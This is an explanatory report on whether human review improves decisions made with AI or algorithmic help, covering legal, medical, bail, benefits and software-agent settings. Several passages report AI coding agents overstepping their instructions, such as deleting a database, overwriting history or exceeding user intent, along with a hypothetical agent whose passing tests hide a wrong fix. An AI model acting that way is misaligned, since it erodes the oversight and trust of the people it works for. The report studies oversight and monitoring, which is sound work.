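Many systems write the answer first and look for supporting sources afterwards. Selecting the evidence first makes unsupported claims less likely, and the third step prevents the model from inventing a quotation. The reviewer sees the quotation under the recommendation without clicking, which matters because few of Kim and colleagues' participants clicked to see the evidence. She can also open the original page with the passage highlighted.

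The researchers tested the assistant with 66 law students, who first received 80 minutes of training. Half of the experiment's reviews took place with the assistant and half without it, in separate rooms. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes for each. Three trained annotators had independently assessed every case beforehand, and the researchers treated the majority view as the right answer.

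Students with the assistant were right about 94% of requirements on average, compared with 88% for those without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points before rounding (6.0% in relative terms). They also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement.

| Requirement | Accuracy without assistant | Accuracy with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed within the time limit | 78% | 88% | 34% |
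| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Every owner of the debt since then | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |

Only the first three gains in accuracy were statistically significant. All the time savings were significant except those for ownership of the debt and the debtor's agreement. The assistant helped most where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. Tracing the ownership of a debt takes more reasoning, and evidence of the debtor's agreement is usually in an obvious place, so finding the relevant passage quickly saved less work.

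Accuracy sometimes rose mainly because students wrongly rejected fewer valid requests. On the date of last payment, the published rates imply that wrong rejections fell from about 42 without the assistant to 23 with it, while the number of defects found rose only from 29 to 31 out of 32. For mismatched amounts, in the last row of the table, students found 17 of 18 defects with the assistant and 11 without it, but they also rejected about five more valid requests. These two changes nearly cancel out in the accuracy figure, although finding more mismatched amounts benefits debtors who would have paid too much.

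Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but across the requirements they also accepted some where students working alone had judged correctly. Citations therefore did not eliminate over-reliance.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the citations, because one group had recommendations with citations and the other had neither. Accurate recommendations alone might have produced much of the improvement. Studies that separate citations from other help provide better evidence. Kim and colleagues tested sources separately, and Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students. Highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the students' time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

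Court staff may also respond differently from students. They have more experience and less time, and after months of accurate recommendations they may stop reading the quotations. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

### Facts and forecasts

The assistant's task suits review because checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. If the assistant gives 4 December 2022 as the date of the last payment, a clerk can check it against one highlighted sentence. Without that sentence highlighted, she might have to search 55 pages.

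A loan officer can't check a forecast against a sentence in a document. If her screen gives self-employment and two recent moves as the reasons for a 30% risk of default, she may confirm both facts and become more confident in the number, although neither fact shows that the number is right. Links to documents would help her check the facts, but the bank has to test the software's forecasts on many past loans.

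Citations also work better for showing that something is in a file than that it is missing. A quotation can prove that the company stated the date of the last payment, but a clerk who wants to verify that the file contains no valid declaration has to search it herself. Listing the pages the software searched could help, though she would still have to read them.

Even an accurate quotation can support a wrong conclusion. In the cook's case, a link to only the total on her June payslip would confirm the software's figure. The link should therefore open the whole payslip, including the line for arrears.

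## Does review make the final decision better?

A caseworker who catches most of the software's errors can still end up with more wrong decisions than the software would have made alone, because he also overturns some correct outputs. Whether his review helps depends on how good he is and, to a surprising degree, on how good the software is.

### Errors caught and errors added

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate, and f the share of correct outputs that reviewers override. After review, the wrong decisions are the wrong outputs that reviewers missed, which make up e(1 − c) of all cases, and the correct outputs that they overrode, which make up (1 − e)f.

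error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose that reviewers catch 60% of wrong outputs and override 2% of correct ones. For 10,000 cases, the formula gives these results:

| Software's error rate | Errors caught | False overrides | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 180 | 5.8% |
| 5% | 300 | 190 | 3.9% |
| 1% | 60 | 198 | 2.38% |

The reviewers are equally good in all three rows, but in the last one they more than double the number of wrong decisions. Review reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, which is the same as

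e > f / (c + f)

These reviewers improve the final decisions only if the software is wrong more than about 3.2% of the time. If an agency switches to much better software and leaves the review step unchanged, the error rate could fall below that level, and review could stop helping without anyone noticing.

The formula assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but a caseworker who sees that an income figure is wrong may replace it with another wrong figure. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, about half of the people who rejected a wrong suggestion under the forcing designs chose another wrong ingredient. If reviewers correct only half of the errors they catch, an error rate of 5% rises to 5.4%.

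It also assumes that c and f stay the same as the software improves, although people override less readily when errors are rare. The rates above correspond to a d' (the measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart) of about 2.3. If reviewers with the same d' became so reluctant to override that they overturned only 0.1% of correct outputs, they would catch only 22% of the wrong ones, but the error rate would still fall from 1% to 0.88%. With very accurate software, a reviewer who looks complacent because they rarely override may therefore do less damage than one who seems more alert. Sending only doubtful cases to review avoids much of the problem, because e is higher among them.

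Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If a missed error does harm M and a false override does harm F, review is worthwhile, before staff costs, when

e × c × M > (1 − e) × f × F

Suppose the agency reviews only proposed refusals, and 1% of them are wrong. For every 10,000 proposed refusals, caseworkers prevent 60 wrongful refusals and approve 198 payments to people who aren't entitled to them. The review increases the total number of errors, but it is worth having if a wrongful refusal does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a wrongful payment, which seems likely when someone could lose their home.

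Review can also do more harm than good if the errors it introduces are more serious than the ones it catches. A pharmacist who dismisses a false warning about two drugs saves a telephone call, but dismissing a correct warning may injure a patient. If 5% of the warnings are false, reviewers catch 300 false warnings and dismiss 190 correct ones. Review then does net harm if each wrong dismissal does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as each catch prevents.

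### Better than which alternative?

The formula compares review with the software alone, but an organisation could also do without the software. Researchers speak of complementarity when the person and the software together outperform the better of the two alone. In terms of errors:

error rate together < the lower of (person's error rate alone, software's error rate alone)

Suppose that unaided caseworkers get 8% of claims wrong. If they work with software that errs 5% of the time, the combined error rate is 3.9%, which is lower than either rate alone. If the software errs only 1% of the time, the combined rate is 2.38%, which is far better than the caseworkers' own rate but worse than the software's. A manager who compared that 2.38% only with the old 8% would report a large improvement.

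In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, software alone and the two together. These experiments gave 370 comparisons. To combine results as different as accuracy and quality ratings, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation. A positive g means the combination did better.

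| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| … in tasks that involve choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| … in tasks that involve creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| … where people alone were better than the software | +0.46 |
| … where the software alone was better than people | −0.54 |

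Software usually helped people, but on average the combination did not outperform the better of the two working alone. The gain in creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be zero, although it differs clearly from the loss in decision tasks. Most final reviews are decision tasks, though rewriting a drafted letter is closer to creation.

The last two rows matter most to an organisation choosing software. In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, people had the final say. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments with the same design and kind of participants, in which software was 73% accurate on two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55%, and people with the software 69%. At identifying birds, people alone reached 81%, and people with the software 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are better at judging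 when to trust the software. If they are right, organisations face an awkward choice, because they tend to buy software for tasks it does better than their staff, and human reviewers were most likely to lower performance on those tasks.

We can't predict from the averages what will happen in a particular office. Results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, and the experiments covered only the tasks researchers chose to study. A person guessing whether a hotel review is fake has little information beyond the text, whereas Allegheny County's call workers had heard the caller and could open records that the risk tool had garbled.

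The better of the two is also not always the right comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the combination with people alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a bank must have a person make the decision, the software's unaided error rate shows how much accuracy the bank loses by following the rule, but the bank can't choose to use the software alone.

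Newer software has not changed the overall pattern. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update limited to generative AI, which produces text and images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the figures, and the agents repeat the work as new studies appear. The first published run covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). When the researchers left out experiments with unusual results, this loss shrank to 0.20.

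Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so most could not have shown whether the person added anything, and those 54 may not be typical. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand. A second AI system, from another company, agreed with 83% of the decisions made after a full reading about which papers to include. These checks are limited, but the result is easier to believe because it matches an analysis that people did themselves on different studies.

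The findings about particular features of the experiments are less certain. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the update, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone. Combinations also did better in the update when people and AI handled different parts of a task. There were signs of this in the 2024 analysis, but from only four comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these results as ideas for new experiments because they tested many overlapping features without correcting for the number of tests.

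### One radiologist or two

A Swedish trial tested a different division of work, rather than just adding a recommendation to the screen. In 2021 and 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination, which is standard in Europe.

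In the other group, software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists saw the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists saw the marks only if they switched them on after reading the images. The researchers told radiologists to recall women in an extra-high-risk group, roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

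*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers found between screenings, after two years of follow-up.

| | With software | Two radiologists, no software |
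|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that came to light between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The group with software had 29% more cancers detected and needed 44% fewer readings, with almost the same number of false alarms. This is strong evidence because the trial was large, assigned women to groups at random, and involved real patients.

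The difference between 82 and 93 missed cancers could easily be due to chance, although the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces fewer missed cases. The researchers designed the trial to show that the rate with software was not more than 20% higher, and it did. Some of these cancers also grow quickly after a screening at which nobody could have seen them.

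Not every extra cancer found is a clear benefit, either. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 had not spread beyond where they began, and some cancers of this kind would never have caused harm. But none of these 23 was of the lowest grade, which makes overdiagnosis less of a worry.

Radiologists often overrode the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women it placed in the extra-high-risk group, leaving about 400 who were not recalled. Even if all 82 later cancers had been among those 400, which is very unlikely, the radiologists would have spared more than 300 women a needless recall. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision, and it is persuasive, at least for recalls.

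We can't tell from MASAI whether the combination was better than the software alone, because no group had software alone. ScreenTrustCAD, the other large Swedish trial, comes closer to making that comparison. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, the software as the only reader detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists did, and the software with one radiologist detected 1.04 times as many. But two radiologists met to review the examinations that the software flagged and decided whether to recall each woman, so they could still reject its false alarms.

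MASAI's result and that of the English reading test, in which radiologists with software detected far fewer of the cancers the software had missed, can both be true. If software points out many cancers that people would have overlooked and misses only a few, radiologists can become worse at finding those few and still detect more cancers in total. In the formula, a low c does little harm if e is also low. Radiologists did detect fewer invasive lobular cancers with the software (31 cases against 40), though this too may be chance.

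Other screening programmes may not see a 29% gain. The trial used one company's software and 16 radiologists, and it changed the number of readers, the scores and the marks at the same time. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, combined several studies in which software sorted examinations. Screening with the software detected about as many cancers as ordinary screening, with 11% fewer recalls. Researchers had set the software to keep the detection rate steady, so a programme's results depend partly on how it sets the software.

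### Judges who depart from risk scores

In many American courts, judges see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Conditions for review are much less favourable than in breast screening because the outcome hasn't happened yet, no test like a biopsy can show who was right, and the tools are only moderately accurate.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research and found only one randomised trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received recommendations from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70% of the time. These judges were no less likely than judges without the recommendations to release people who went on to offend, or to be too strict with people who did not.

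It is hard to tell whether judges were wise to depart from the software's advice. If a judge releases someone against that advice, the court eventually learns how it turned out, but nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers can partly get round this where courts assign cases to judges at random. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so the outcomes of people whom only the lenient judges release give some idea of what those jailed by strict judges would have done if released.

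*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, used random assignment in this way to study bail decisions in an American city. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The study covered 62 judges, so that 10% is only about six people.

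The successful judges in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's study seem to have differed from the others in which facts they relied on. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. Both groups relied on facts that the algorithm did not use, but only the successful judges chose facts that mattered. Allegheny County's workers did well partly because they had information that the software lacked. The bail study suggests that such information helps only people who can tell which parts of it are relevant.

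But algorithms did not always make better decisions than judges. According to an analysis that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, following the Public Safety Assessment alone in the randomised trial would have produced more mistakes than the judges made and led to cash bail too often. By contrast, a different model that researchers built from bail data could, in a simulation, have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. A court therefore can't rely on studies of another court's software to decide how much discretion to allow.

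Reviewers can also treat groups differently when they depart from a tool's recommendations. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research from Kentucky, where judges disregarded recommendations for lenient treatment more often when the defendant was Black. The tool was part of a bail reform, but it increased racial disparities and did not lead to more releases overall. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same score. But following the Virginia tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, and judges prevented some of that harm by departing from it.

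Judges can disagree about whether an override improves a decision or makes it worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that strict judges accept more needless detention to prevent crime, while lenient judges accept more crime to avoid needless detention. They therefore put different values on M and F in the cost formula. At sentencing, judges also consider punishment and deterrence, which a risk score does not measure.

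### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

If most judges' overrides are no better than random, a court might do better to apply the recommendations automatically. Few people want this, and not only because they worry about errors. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) observes that people may regard human decisions as morally superior and more legitimate than decisions by rule. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin took a related view when they allowed risk scores in sentencing. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), both courts considered the scores acceptable because judges could still decide how much weight to give them.

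One such reason is responsibility. A decision that can take away someone's liberty or home should be made by a person who can explain it and answer for it. Another is dignity. Someone who loses a benefit because people with similar records are usually ineligible may object that nobody considered her own case, even if the refusal was correct. A third is the chance of a hearing, where she can tell her side to a person who has to listen before deciding.

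These are good reasons for review, but they apply only if the reviewer has the power to change the result. The school cook's delayed pay rise made her income look too high. If she explains the arrears to a caseworker who cannot correct the figure, she has not had a hearing. Telling her that a person considered her claim would also be misleading, and arguably less respectful than a letter saying that a computer refused it. And a caseworker who could not have decided otherwise bears little responsibility for the decision, although he may still be blamed because he signed it, as Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes.

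The reply holds even if reviewers rarely override the recommendation. A judge who listens with an open mind and then follows the recommendation has still given the defendant a hearing, because a good enough argument could have changed her decision.

Software can also weaken responsibility in people who do have the power to decide. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. She suggests that judges expected less blame for a mistake because they could point to the recommendation if the defendant went on to commit a crime. The judges may have had good reason to be more lenient, but a judge who is influenced by who will be blamed is not the responsible author that the argument calls for.

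Having people make the final decision also introduces errors, which we can estimate with the error formula. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 proposed refusals are wrong. If caseworkers review every one, 40 people lose support they are entitled to, and 198 others receive money they are not entitled to. The agency could instead offer a review to anyone who asks for one. If 500 people ask, including 60 of the 100 whom the software wrongly refused, then 12% of the reviewed refusals are wrong, compared with 1% of all refusals. The same caseworkers would then correct many more errors than they introduce, reversing 36 wrong refusals and about 9 correct ones.

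| | Wrongful refusals left | Undue payments | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Review of every refusal | 40 | 198 | 238 |
| Review on request | 64 | 9 | 73 |

Review on request gives a hearing to everyone who asks for one, takes a twentieth of the work of a full review and leaves the fewest wrong decisions. But it leaves 24 more people wrongly refused than a full review does. Reviewing everything is the better choice if a wrongful refusal does more than about eight times as much harm as an undue payment. It may also be fairer, since 40 of the people wrongly refused never asked for a review, and some of them probably didn't know they could.

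## What happens when software produces more than people can read?

A housing caseworker who reviews a refusal has one recommendation to check. Suppose a developer at the agency asks an AI agent to fix the fault that counted the school cook's arrears as regular pay. An hour later the agent has changed 600 lines of code, written 30 tests, run dozens of commands and produced a half-page summary. She has to approve all of this, and reading it properly would take most of her afternoon.

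A reviewer will probably read only some of the output, and may never see the part that is wrong. For example, if one page of a 60-page report contains a serious error and she reads 15 pages picked at random, she has a 25% chance of reading that page. If she catches 60% of the errors she sees, her chance of catching this one is 15%. She could read a summary instead, but it may well repeat the error if the same system wrote both.

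Tests can mislead in the same way. Suppose the agent fixed the cook's case by ignoring any pay above a claimant's usual monthly amount. All 30 of its tests pass, confirming that her June income is now correct. But the software now also ignores genuine pay rises, and the agent wrote no test for those.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that developers have to check both the code an agent produces and the actions it takes along the way. A developer can reject bad code later, but if the agent has deleted the only copy of a database, rejecting its work won't bring the data back.

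### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

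| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline. He et al. estimate that developers' own use of AI accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times, though the exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use it.

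The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The changes were also longer, so the lines of code per reviewer probably rose more than threefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers can approve without comment because they have read a good change carefully, or because it is the quickest way to get through their queue.

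Despite this, the usual warning signs hardly changed. Developers merged 91% of pull requests at the start and 85% at the end. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the lost reviews had been stopping many changes that visibly broke the product, reverts should have risen without them, so this is fairly good evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

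The revert rate is weak evidence about slower or less visible damage. Developers revert a change only if somebody notices the fault and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. A security hole that nobody has exploited, or a rule that underpays a few claimants, can stay in the code for years without a revert. The number of failures can also grow while the rate stays flat. At a 2% revert rate, 1,000 changes produce 20 reverts and 3,100 changes produce 62. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because more lenient reviewers would keep it high. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

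Other companies may see less of this, since this one put no limit on AI tool spending and had a public target to meet. But human review is also limited in parts of open-source software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For people who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% for this group in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the shortfall.

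### How developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about what they do before, during and after an agent's work. Most used agents every day, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews revealed four kinds of oversight:

- setting limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete
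- planning the work with the agent and splitting it into small tasks
- watching the agent work, and stopping it if it goes wrong
- reading and testing the result.

Developers rarely watched an agent at work, perhaps because their tasks were small enough to check afterwards. Reviewing the agent's code was harder than reviewing their own, because they had to work out how unfamiliar code worked. They also had to reread everything after each correction, because an agent asked to fix one line may change several others.

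Many of the developers had adopted shortcuts.

| Shortcut | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Judging the work by the agent's plan | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treating passing tests as proof | The tests leave out a case or check for the wrong result |
| Glancing over changes and summaries | The fault is in a detail |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer can't recognise a mistake |

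One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit". Another read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Several developers were stricter with code that had to fit into an existing product than with prototypes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair for a throwaway prototype, but much less so for software that decides housing claims. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, and people who give agents longer tasks may work differently.

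### Approving one action after another

Many agents can ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Most requests may well be harmless, so these figures don't prove that users are careless.

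A test with a known right answer is more revealing. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check.

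Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners about their habits. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they checked requests more carefully when these involved writing or deleting something or gaining extra privileges.

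Even a careful user may not learn much from an agent's request for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31 of them, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

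Experienced users tend to stop approving each action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests they have moved from approving steps to watching for trouble. This is plausible, but the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

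### Forty changes a day and time for 25

Suppose a team produces 40 changes a day and its reviewers have 400 minutes a day to read them, enough for 25 changes at 16 minutes each. If every change has to wait for a review, the backlog grows by 15 a day. After 20 working days, 300 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 days. After 40 working days, a new one will wait 24.

Corrections make the shortage worse because each corrected change must be read again. If reviewers send back one change in five each time they read, 25 readings clear only 20 changes on average.

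This comparison of the team's options ignores corrections and assumes that 4 of the 40 changes contain a serious fault. Reviewers catch 60% of faults if they spend 16 minutes on a change and 30% if they spend 10. An automated check can find half of the faults, and the 25 changes it ranks as riskiest contain 80% of the remaining faults.

| Response | Changes released per day | Faults released per day | Growth in backlog per day |
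|---|---|---|---|
| Read 25 and hold the rest | 25 | 1.0 | 15 |
| Limit output to 25 and read them all | 25 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Read 25 and release the rest unread | 40 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Skim all 40 | 40 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Run the automated check, then read the riskiest 25 | 40 | 1.0 | 0 |

A team releases exactly as many changes by limiting output as by holding the excess in a queue. A team that won't release unread code therefore loses nothing by limiting output, and it avoids building up changes that go out of date while they wait. The limit reduces releases by 15 changes a day only if the team would otherwise have released those changes unread or relied on the automated check. Managers who count merged pull requests will find a limit hard to impose. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise deciding in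 advance which changes may skip human review.

The last row looks best, assuming reviewers catch 60% of the faults that the automated check missed. If those faults are also harder for people to find, and reviewers catch only 30%, about 1.5 faults a day get through. Automated reviewers also give people more to read. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid.

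### Smaller tasks, plans and irreversible actions

Smaller tasks make each change easier to understand, and a reviewer can reject one change and keep the rest. But splitting 600 lines into ten pieces doesn't reduce the amount to read, and somebody also has to check that the pieces work together.

Reviewing a plan can save far more reading. If the agent's plan for the arrears fix includes "ignore pay above the usual monthly amount", the developer can spot the mistake in one sentence, before the agent writes any code. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission requests. People seem to engage with plans, though they may reject a sound one because they prefer another approach. They still have to check that the agent kept to the plan.

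An organisation could also require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions agents take through its public interface for developers, and estimates that 0.8% appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a person would need to approve two of every 250 actions.

However, fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action. A second group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and opening private data. A third relied on an automated check.

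The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but people who used them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who were asked to approve every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually approved the requests. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133. The experiment shows that picking out consequential actions is not enough if the user has no clear reason to refuse. It doesn't show that fewer requests made people less careful, because the designs differed in several ways.

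Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and show more clearly whether an action can be undone. Making the action reversible is often even better. If the agency keeps deleted files for 30 days, it can recover from a mistakenly approved deletion in a few minutes. Backups can't undo sending an email or leaking data, so those actions still need a check beforehand.

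### Can automated checks replace reading?

Where people read badly, there is a strong case for replacing much of their reading with automated checks. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers had refused only six of those it missed, so combining the two would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. An automated check can also examine the two-hundredth command exactly as it examined the first. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, says that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats that use its automated review.

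One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed went further, arguing that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured exactly what the product should do.

But an automated check can detect a dangerous action and still be wrong about what the user wanted. An earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. These misses occurred even though Anthropic had hidden the agent's explanations from the check to keep them from influencing its verdict. The company says the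 check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The arrears fix would be even harder to catch, because no single action in it is dangerous. The code runs, the tests pass, and a second AI model that compares the code with the plan will find that they match. The mistake is in how the plan defines income, and a reviewer has to know the benefit rules to see it.

This reply doesn't show that people should read all 600 lines, because a caseworker could prepare test examples instead. Before the agent starts, the caseworker could choose ten payslips, including one with arrears and one with a permanent pay rise, and write down the correct income for each. The agent's code would fail on the pay rise, and the developer would know where to look. The examples would take perhaps an hour to prepare, but they would catch errors only in the kinds of claim the caseworker thought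 to include.

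## How can an organisation tell whether its review works?

An organisation can test its reviewers in much the same way as the caseworker's ten payslips would test the agent's code. A signature on every decision is much weaker evidence than such a test that reviewers are checking anything, as two systems in Poland and the United States show. Both systems used simple rules rather than machine learning, and both left the last step to a person.

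### Two systems with a person at the end

In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". It scored 24 answers, 8 taken from existing records and 16 entered by a counsellor during an interview. About a third ended up in the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes. They could not appeal, but the counsellor could change the profile.

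*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor on average, so a rate of 0.58% works out to an average of between one and two changes per counsellor.

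Counsellors who changed a profile had to justify the change in writing, and saw a green on-screen warning that the system registered every change. Interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, or about 20 seconds per question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider the results in detail, and also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

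In a document on the Sejm's website explaining the bill to abolish profiling, the government said that the counsellor took the final decision. But policymakers had promoted the tool as objective, in contrast to the subjective judgement of the same counsellors.

Profiling ended on 14 June 2019. The Supreme Audit Office had found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and 44% of job centres had called it useless in their daily work. Flaszyńska (2020) attributes the decision mainly to an evaluation in the job centres and a June 2018 judgment by Poland's constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny. The court accepted the lack of a separate appeal but struck down another provision because, as AlgorithmWatch explains, parliament should have set out in law which data the tool could use instead of leaving this to the government. The system therefore ended because its data rules had the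 wrong legal form, not because counsellors rarely corrected it.

The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checked claims against a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay for each test or treatment, and sent mismatches to the company's doctors to deny. ProPublica, which reviewed internal documents with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

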